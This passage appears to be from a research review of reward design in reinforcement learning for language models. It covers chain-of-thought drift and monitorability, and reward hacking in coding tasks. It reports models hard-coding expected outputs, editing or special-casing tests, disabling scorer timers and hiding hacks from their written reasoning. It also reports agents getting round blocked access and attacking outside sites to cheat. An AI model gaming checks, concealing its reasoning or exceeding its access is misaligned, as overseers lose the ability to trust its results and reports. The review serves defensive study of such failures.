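Pang and Wang tried a similar change in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets. A small model trained on ordinary puzzles reached a success rate of 24% after 60 steps, then fell below 10%. When half the puzzles had to be solved within two moves of the shortest solution, the success rate climbed to about 30%. The researchers caution that Sokoban has no clear division between derivation and enumeration, so this is only weak evidence that training tasks requiring efficient solutions help more widely.

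The main result also depends on the choice of model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the familiar tasks after training, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% after just 20 steps. The researchers chose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct because it was between these extremes. A stronger model might not return to listing cases until the problems were much harder.

### When a list wins

The two experiments involve different kinds of enumeration. A model that lists the eastbound trains copies labels from the prompt, and even at the hardest level the list has only 16 entries. A model that tries digit strings has to search for a correct one, and each extra digit makes ten times as many strings possible.

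The verifiers also differ. Extensional verification accepts the list of trains at every level of difficulty, so listing becomes more attractive as the rule gets harder to find. The verifier for the string problems accepts only inputs that produce the required output, and it reduces the score for submitting extra guesses. Enumeration can succeed there only if correct strings are common enough to find within the token limit.

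In both experiments, enumeration became more common as problems got harder. It earned reward for the copy of Olmo trained with extensional verification, but for Mono it was a poor strategy left over after training. It may have persisted in Mono because guessing sometimes worked on the shorter training problems, so reinforcement learning only weakly discouraged it. The harder sets were used only for testing, so the model couldn't learn from its failures on them.

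Neither experiment included people. *Constraints and Preferences in Inductive Learning* (Medin, Wattenmaker and Michalski, 1986) compared people with a computer program at finding rules from examples, but a comparison of people with language models on the train puzzles would have to give both the same instructions and the same reward. People who knew that a list would earn full marks might write one too, but they would be much less likely to try 15,385 digit strings by hand.

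Listing cases can also be the right way to finish a derivation. One problem from the 2025 AIME asks for which number bases $b$ above 9 the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. In ordinary notation, $b+7$ must divide $9b+7$. Mixed rewrote $9b+7$ as $9(b+7)-56$, so $b+7$ must divide 56. It then listed all eight divisors of 56 and found the two bases, 21 and 49. Mono rearranged the equation differently, checked only the divisors of 7, and found just 49.

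## What happens to the written reasoning during training

In the experiments with trains and digit strings, the verifier checked the final answer and ignored the reasoning before it. Most RLVR works this way, so a model can earn full reward for reasoning that a person would never write or couldn't follow. Suppose a model writes reasoning $z$ and then an answer $a$. Its expected reward is

$$\sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,q(z), \qquad q(z) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)\,v(x,a)$$

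where $q(z)$ is the average reward after writing $z$. Training favors reasoning that makes a correct answer more likely. If a clear explanation and an obscure one lead to the right answer equally often, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. On long calculations the text still has to carry the intermediate results, but it can carry them in any form the model can use.

Often the only part of training that favors human wording is the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which learned from human text. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with a version of GRPO to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The verifier accepted both "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". When the reward ignored length and there was no such penalty, the share of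 shorter wordings ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. The outputs were single sentences rather than chains of thought, but the same thing could happen to any wording that doesn't affect the reward.

### Length bias in GRPO

Reasoning often gets longer during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Some of that growth is useful, but Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that the original GRPO formula also lengthens answers for no good reason. Without clipping and the reference penalty, it changes the parameters in the direction

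$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,1},\ldots,y_{i,t-1})$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$. Dividing by $|y_i|$ spreads the advantage over all the tokens in the attempt.

Suppose two wrong answers, one with 100 tokens and the other with 1,000, each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short answer and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the short answer's tokens ten times as strongly. Between two correct answers with an advantage of +1, training favors the shorter one. The formula therefore lengthens answers mainly on problems the model usually gets wrong, which may be one reason models' failed attempts at ARC puzzles tended to be long.

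Liu and colleagues' correction, called Dr. GRPO, removes the division by each answer's length. If we divide by a constant of 1,000 instead, every token in both wrong answers gets −0.001. They reported that models trained with Dr. GRPO used fewer tokens without losing accuracy. Reasoning can still grow longer when longer attempts succeed more often.

### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero also mixed languages, often English and Chinese, within a single chain of thought. A verifier that checks only the final number cannot penalize this. For its next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.

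The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that an extra reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance. Switching languages may have helped the model a little, or the extra reward may have competed with the reward for correct answers. Mixing languages is a fairly mild form of drift, because someone who reads both languages can still follow the text.

### Reasoning that no longer affects the answer

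Text can remain in a model's solutions after it has stopped being useful. Suppose a model needs written steps to rotate a small grid of numbers early in training, but later learns to produce the rotated grid directly. The steps still appear in its successful attempts, and GRPO gives their tokens the same advantage as the answer's tokens. Without a length penalty, omitting the steps does not increase the reward.

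Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked for this in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained with RLVR on 40 tasks such as geometry problems, small sudokus and operations on grids of numbers. To find out whether the reasoning affected the answer, they cut it off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and made the model answer at once. If $p_k$ is the probability that the model then gives to its original answer, the causal importance of the reasoning is

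$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 at every token, the score is zero. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 during the second, the score is about 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

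The second measure, sufficiency, tests whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues deleted the answer from the text and had GPT-4o-mini work it out from what remained, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scored 1 if both attempts gave the same answer and 0 otherwise.

During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with low scores tended to keep them, and both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On the geometry problems, the model wrote out slopes, line equations and where the lines crossed. On one of the grid tasks, the model became more accurate while its written reasoning shrank to a vague plan, with none of the operations worked through.

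A model can have a low causal importance score even if it didn't have its answer before it began writing. If it needs the first tenth of its reasoning to find the answer and spends the rest checking, the score is only about 0.05.

Stronger evidence comes from a second set of training runs, in which Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, with all other settings unchanged. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average about 5 points less accurate than those trained to answer immediately. On the remaining tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. The written reasoning was therefore unnecessary on the first group of tasks, probably because the problems were short enough for the model's fixed number of layers.

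Training on a few worked examples before reinforcement learning changed the outcome considerably. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers trained the model on reasoning written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, without the final answers.

| Worked examples per task | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy leveled off at about 30% without worked examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Adding either measure to the reward generally raised both and left accuracy about the same.

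The models in this study had at most 7 billion parameters and no earlier training in writing long reasoning, so the share of tasks with unused reasoning could be quite different for frontier models.

### Length penalties

The most direct way to discourage unnecessary text is to pay more for shorter correct answers. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, used the reward

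$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\alpha}{|y|^{\gamma}} & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ control the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a correct answer earns 1.4 at 100 tokens, 1.2 at 400 and 1.04 at 10,000. Cutting 300 tokens from the 400-token answer therefore raises its reward by 0.2, while cutting 300 from the 10,000-token answer raises it by less than 0.001. The intended effect is to shorten answers to easy problems and leave room for long reasoning on hard ones. A wrong answer earns nothing, however short it is.

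This would not work well with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation. If a group contained two attempts, both correct, with 9,000 and 10,000 tokens, their rewards would be 1.042 and 1.040. After the division, their advantages would be +1 and −1, as far apart as those of a right answer and a wrong one. Ling and colleagues avoided this by using an algorithm that subtracts the average of the other rewards from each reward and doesn't rescale the difference.

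Researchers took two models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, trained them only on school mathematics problems, and then tested them on three sets of increasing difficulty.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, school mathematics | 76.5% | 86.3% | 720 | 411 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 82.9% | 85.1% | 5,446 | 3,606 |
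| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 27.7% | 33.7% | 15,643 | 13,327 |
| 7 billion parameters, school mathematics | 92.6% | 90.1% | 1,629 | 218 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 91.3% | 4,141 | 1,906 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 54.7% | 55.7% | 12,816 | 9,056 |

The larger model used 87% fewer tokens on school mathematics and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. The smaller model became more accurate on every test, but this could be due to extra training rather than shorter answers, since the table compares it with the model before any training. The researchers also cut off training attempts at 2,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, which would push the models toward shorter answers even without the formula. A one-point change on 30 AIME problems is too small to mean much.

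Shorter reasoning can be easier to read. In one of Ling and colleagues' examples, two friends need $200 and have earned $83 and $91. The original model used 265 tokens, including a complete second version of the solution. The trained model used 54 tokens to add the earnings and subtract the total from 200. But once a model has stopped repeating itself, it can only shorten its reasoning further by cutting something else, such as connecting words or whole steps.

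Clark and colleagues observed the loss of connecting words when they added a length penalty to their sentence-writing task:

$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\,f(y) - \lambda|y|$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the sentence describes the event correctly, $f$ is 1 if it has the right format, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each token. The experiments used token penalties of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Without the reference penalty, even the smallest token penalty made the model leave out the optional "that" more than 98% of the time. People are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

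The reference penalty makes the change more gradual. At the optimum, saving $\Delta$ tokens multiplies a wording's odds by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. The experiment used $\beta = 0.04$. At that value, a model that began with an even split between two wordings, one of them a token shorter, would end up using the shorter one 56% of the time with a length penalty $\lambda$ of 0.01 per token, and 92% of the time with a penalty of 0.1.

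The habit spread to similar phrases that weren't in the training tasks, such as "sure that" and "so that", but little further. Of four unrelated wording choices, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" toward "the old house's roof", and only without the reference penalty. Leaving out "that" hardly makes a sentence harder to understand, and Clark and colleagues didn't test any readers. The experiment shows that a length penalty can make wording less like human wording, but it doesn't show that people can't understand the result.

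In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose chains of thought had become less useful for detecting what the model was doing, in one case because the reasoning had been compressed. Further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output reversed at least some of this loss in all three.

A length penalty may also change how a model solves a problem, just as a tighter token limit led Pang and Wang's model to use derivation more often.

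### Wording that is hard to understand

Clark and colleagues also analyzed chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 existing models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading, such as long strings of nouns, rare word pairs, long distances between related words, and nouns used as verbs ("calendar it").

All nine of the strongest models used rare word pairs more often than good student essays on the same topics did. They also more often gave an inanimate subject a verb that normally needs a person or an animal, as in "this asymmetry bites". Using software to translate the models' sentences into Japanese and back made most of the difficult features less common, especially in chats and coding sessions, so there was usually a more ordinary way to say roughly the same thing. Translation's tendency to make any text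 more ordinary can't fully explain this drop, because translation hardly changed the word-pair measure for the Llama models or the Olmo base model.

In the Olmo family, the effects grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and grew again in the version trained to reason. Clark and colleagues suspect that RLVR is partly responsible, because it rewards correct answers and no longer depends on people's judgments of the text. That is plausible, but the Olmo versions also differ in other training. Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, so the trend isn't inevitable.

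The analysis covered only the models' replies to users. The models' private reasoning could be harder to read, since developers have less reason to train it for clarity, or easier, if a model explains each step at length. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions that changes could spread between the replies and the reasoning because the same model writes both.

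### Reasoning that is not written down

Some reasoning never appears in the text. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening. In the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

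One of these properties is that models have needed to write out their work on hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news article on the AISI study, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty and don't measure how many steps the model carried out internally.

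Reinforcement learning may not be the main reason models get better at reasoning without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models were better at this when their base models had lower perplexity, meaning they predicted text better. Some changes to the models' architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning could instead make models better at controlling what their written reasoning contained.

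draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link with perplexity. The post also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which reuses its layers and so can do more serial work before writing each token.

An earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating Chain of Thought Monitorability*, was more reassuring. It found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of that time didn't seem to make monitoring much harder. These findings can be true alongside the later, less reassuring ones, because a long chain of thought gives a reader more to check, but newer models can solve more problems without one.

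Training can also make a model less likely to mention a behavior in its reasoning while the behavior continues. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run, not part of any released model, where the reasoning text influenced the reward. The model sometimes exploited flaws in how the reward was measured, which is called reward hacking. The share of these hacks that it didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

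### How people describe their own thinking

People's accounts of their thinking are incomplete too. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason.

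Accounts given during a task are often better than explanations given afterward. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud can report much of what they are paying attention to, though not the processes that brought it to mind. For example, a chess player might be able to name the moves they are considering but not say why they thought of them.

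A person's rough notes can be as hard to follow as a model's reasoning, with missing steps and private abbreviations. But someone who writes up a solution for a teacher or colleague usually gets questions about the confusing parts and learns to explain them. A model gets no such feedback from a verifier that checks only the answer.

When a calculation is too long for a standard transformer to finish in one pass through its layers, the model must write down information it needs for the answer, whereas a person working silently may write down almost nothing. The model's text may still be unreadable, and when a problem is short enough to solve in one pass, the text may have nothing to do with the answer.

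## Designing rewards that do not favour shortcuts

A model can learn to use shortcuts even when the verifier rejects most of them, because the selection rule favours any shortcut that passes more often than honest work does.

### When a shortcut beats honest work

Suppose a model can approach a set of hard programming tasks in two ways. It can work honestly, which produces a correct program with probability $q$ and earns a reward of 1 when it does. It can also take a shortcut by writing a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, which passes the verifier with probability $a$ and earns the same reward. The model's average reward lies between $a$ and $q$, so when $a > q$ the shortcut earns more than average and training favors it.

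If honest work succeeds 5% of the time, a verifier that catches 90% of shortcuts still favours them, because the 10% that pass give shortcuts twice the average reward of honest work. The verifier would have to catch more than 95% of shortcuts for honest work to be rewarded more. On easier tasks, where honest work succeeds 60% of the time, catching half of the shortcuts would be enough.

Developers can also subtract a penalty $\lambda$ for a caught shortcut. The shortcut then earns $a - (1-a)\lambda$ on average, which is less than $q$ when

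$$\lambda > \frac{a-q}{1-a}$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.05/0.90, or about 0.06. It can be this small because the verifier catches nine out of ten shortcuts. However, the verifier has to distinguish shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, which a pass-or-fail test doesn't do.

It may also accuse honest attempts. Suppose it flags a share $f$ of them, whether or not they are correct, and a flagged attempt loses its reward and pays the penalty. Honest work then earns $q(1-f) - f\lambda$, and the penalty has to satisfy

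$$\frac{a-q(1-f)}{1-a-f} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{q(1-f)}{f}$$

The penalty has an upper limit because a model can also give up at once and get zero reward. If the penalty is too high, the reward for honest work falls below zero. These are the limits for $a = 10\%$ and $q = 5\%$.

| Honest attempts flagged | Smallest penalty that works | Largest penalty that works |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06 | No limit |
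| 10% | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.108 | 0.117 |
| 40% | None | None |

Once the verifier flags more than about 31% of honest attempts, no penalty makes honest work the best option on these tasks.

### Random errors and repeatable errors

Verifiers also make mistakes when nothing is trying to fool them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random mistakes do to training with GRPO. Let $J$ be the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. If $p$ is the model's probability of answering incorrectly, it changes at the rate

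$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ depends on the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When $J$ is positive, incorrect answers die out. When it is zero, nothing changes on average, and when it is negative, incorrect answers take over. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has a $J$ of 0.5, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training would need about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. It would still end up in the same place. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python with artificial errors in the reward, and learning did reverse at about $J = 0$.

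Other experiments mostly agree with the theory. *Checking the Checkers* describes a run in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, although the theory predicts that it would just learn more slowly.

The theory is less reassuring about shortcuts, because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones, while a model settles into particular methods of producing answers. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program and 1% of the incorrect ones, so $J$ is 0.99. Suppose also that the 1% all comes from one trick that always passes, while honest attempts pass 5% of the time. As the model uses the trick more often, the verifier accepts a larger share of incorrect answers, and the high $J$ measured before training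 no longer applies.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added repeatable errors to a verifier. Their models learned sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, but the verifier also rewarded any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound arithmetic. Nearly every attempt then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from, and accuracy stalled at 64%. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up its output. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

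The outcome depended on how common the word was at the start and on whether attempts containing it were usually better or worse than average. Words that went with worse attempts led to collapse if they were common and faded away if they were rare. The overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A verifier that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less damage than one that accepted errors in only one direction, although the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at first.

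Rejecting correct answers did less harm than accepting incorrect ones. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected everything written in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and improved anyway.

Real test suites can have many errors without creating a shortcut that a model can use repeatedly. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks. Some runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the others used about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, yet the two groups of runs finished within 0.2 points of each other on new tasks. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs had real bugs, but the bugs were varied, the model already made them before training, and they didn't become more common over 400 training steps. Two other small models gave broadly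 similar results. The bugs seem to have been ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, though a larger model or a longer run might exploit the tests more systematically.

### Reward hacking in programming tasks

Programming offers many repeatable shortcuts because a model can often read or change the tests. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for reward hacking in OpenAI's o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reports it in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was 30% or more on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks.

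In one RE-Bench task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running software for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step the scorer used to measure time. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. In the calculation above, a visible scorer raises $a$ and a harder task lowers $q$.

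o3 could apparently recognise that its plan wasn't what the user wanted. When METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Instructions had little effect, however. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task, with 20 runs per prompt. The model planned a hack in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended.

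In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered existing programming tests to contradict the task description. For instance, a function that should return 4 had to return 5 to pass. They told the models to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks based on bugs in real software projects and 2.9% of short competition problems. Some models edited the tests. Others redefined what "equal" meant or wrote code that recognized the test and treated it as a special case.

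A detailed instruction reduced cheating on competition problems with two contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt, but 1% under a prompt that told it to stop and explain what was wrong with the tests. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. Telling a model what to do instead may work better than telling it not to cheat.

Most real tasks are solvable, and the rates were much lower on those. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard competition problems in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The agent running GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its program 0.7% of the time on the 145 clear problems, but did so on four of the nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers. One of these has many correct pairs of numbers, but the test accepts only (20250126, 1). The agents from Anthropic and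 Google also did this more often on the nine problems, on three and two of them respectively.

Newer models still cheat. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. This made the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, almost impossible to measure. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR also found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

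Rogero cites two higher figures. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack an early version of a benchmark called MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that Opus had looked up a known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured lower rates, ranging from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

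These rates aren't comparable because they measure different acts, such as disabling a timer and looking up a published fix, which a developer might want. Rogero also notes that studies disagree about whether more capable models hack more often. It seems safer to conclude that hacking is widespread, which fits *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), where nearly every frontier model tried to hack an environment designed to prevent it.

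### How readily models learn to hack

None of those tests involved training the models. Experiments that do have given mixed results. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers varied the settings and the mix of exploits but still couldn't get high rates of exploitation.

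They then fine-tuned models on worked examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, and Qwen fewer than 5%.

In a different experiment, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters learned to hack in every run. The prompt named `run_tests()` as the function that would check the program, and a flaw allowed the model to supply its own version of that function. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, it would have tried the hack in only about one of every five training steps, each of which had 256 attempts. Hacking still became the model's main approach within 80 to 100 steps, and the trained model hacked about 79% of new problems.

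The main difference is probably that this trick worked on every problem. In EleutherAI's set, the verifier often changed from one problem to the next, so each exploit got much less reinforcement. That would also explain why a small starting share was enough in one experiment but not the other, although the two differ in several other ways.

### How people respond to similar incentives

METR paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores. It knows of only one case of a person using the kind of hack it saw in models. But people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. METR says it might have seen more elaborate cheating if it had prevented the simple kind.

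People respond to targets in ways that their designers didn't intend. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2005) studied Chicago schools after the city attached consequences to test scores. Reading and mathematics scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test, but younger students did no better on a state test with lower stakes. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for suspicious answer patterns in the same city. It estimated that teachers or administrators seriously cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how many did.

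At least three things could make people cheat less than models. First, a model can write a program in seconds that intercepts the scorer, while a person needs time and some specialist knowledge, and may lose a job if caught. Second, people may have fewer opportunities to cheat. A teacher, for example, usually can't rewrite the exam. Third, people have norms against cheating.

Dice experiments come close to isolating the effect of norms. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which people privately saw a random result, such as a die roll, and earned more by reporting a higher one. Lying took no effort and nobody could catch an individual liar, yet participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The researchers conclude that people care about both being honest and appearing honest.

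A norm works like a penalty that people incur even when nobody catches them. If the penalty is $c$, a shortcut is worth $a - c$ to them. A basic RLVR reward has no such term. A model may have picked up something similar from human text or earlier training, but if dishonest attempts keep earning more reward, reinforcement learning will tend to erode it. It is harder to say whether years of bonuses do the same to people, though the Chicago results suggest that it is possible.

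### Hiding, varying and isolating the tests

The simplest remedy is to hide the tests from the model. In ImpossibleBench, this cut successful cheating almost to zero but also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks, because models use test results to find their own mistakes. Making the tests read-only restored most of that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, but a model could still read the expected answers and write them into its program.

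Developers can show the model some tests and hold back others, which catches programs that only memorize the visible ones. This works less well against programs that happen to be right on most inputs. In one of Gabor and colleagues' examples, Claude Code solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all large ones. In three cases, a program that used a rough rule like this also passed the hidden tests, because those tests had the same gaps as the visible ones. Some genuine attempts failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. A language model that read the code was better than the hidden tests at distinguishing shortcuts from genuine attempts.

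Changing a problem's surface details, as with the renamed trains, causes answers that depend on particular names or values to fail. This works only when someone can change those details without changing the correct solution, and it doesn't catch a wrong rule that still gives correct answers after the change.

Developers can also find the weakest tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted which ones passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This predicted fairly well where wrong rewards would later occur (a rank correlation of 0.80). *Checking the Checkers* reports that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrong rewards. Having a language model write the repairs is risky, though, because in one audit 62% of the tests it wrote rejected the correct program.

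The scorer should also run where the model can't access it. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which this kind of hardening reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. But a protected scorer can still measure the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of tests on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a task that rewarded faster training code. The model moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer measured almost none of it.

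Isolation also gets harder as models get better at breaking into systems. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the ways its agents could reach GitHub, where they could find solutions, the agents tried other commands. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the website Hugging Face and several other targets, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

A model may need an acceptable alternative to cheating when a task is impossible. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. Rewarding models for stopping during training would be difficult. In the earlier example, stopping would have to earn more than 0.10 to beat the shortcut and less than 0.05 to keep the model from stopping on solvable tasks. Developers could avoid this conflict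 by mixing in tasks they know to be impossible and giving the reward for stopping only on those tasks.

### Grading steps, proofs and rubrics

A verifier that reads the working can, in principle, separate a sound argument from a lucky guess. The usual tool is a process reward model, a language model trained to score each step. However, a model can learn to write steps that only look right. *Checking the Checkers* describes a model trained with GRPO against such a scorer. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so wording must have produced much of the gain. In another experiment, using step scores as the main reward cut a small model's accuracy on school mathematics from 71% to 31%. Researchers avoided this by using the step scorer only when every attempt in a group had failed, so its scores could never outweigh a correct answer.

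Formal proofs in Lean are the strictest way to grade working, because a persuasive style doesn't help. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended problem. For example, a theorem about every even prime greater than 2 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. *Checking the Checkers* also describes an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including empty statements of this kind and others that were impossible to prove. When a system translated ordinary answers into Lean before proving them, 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. Most tasks people give models have no formal version.

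For essays or medical advice, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. Both the rubric and the judge can fail. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that an answer didn't really meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, but when other judges compared the answers without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts. Training had improved the model's rubric scores while making its answers worse in some way the rubric didn't cover.

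Training can also exploit odd weaknesses in a judge. One judge tended to approve anything that opened like reasoning, and after training against it, 94% of a model's outputs had become the words "Thought Process:". Training the judge to resist such phrases prevented collapse in one set of runs, but a new search still found others that fooled it 9% to 31% of the time. Rogero describes a milder case at OpenAI, which used a learned reward to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. Answers that mentioned goblins happened to score higher, and several versions of ChatGPT started bringing them up.

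### Penalties and other changes to training

The study with the `run_tests()` loophole also compared several remedies. A monitor flagged suspected hacks, and the researchers either penalized those attempts or screened them out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero with penalties and at 0.9% with screening, and the models wrote slightly better programs than a model trained without the loophole.

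The penalty worked better than screening with real monitors, which make mistakes. One monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5, read each solution and caught about 85% to 95% of the hacks, but it was right only about half the time overall because it flagged so many honest attempts. Using it as a penalty still limited hacking, while using it for screening failed to do so in two of three runs. The models learned less about programming with either method, as the calculation with false accusations would suggest.

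Screening is weaker than penalising hacks because it only removes the caught ones from the group, whereas a penalty makes them less probable. Every hack that screening misses still counts as a full success.

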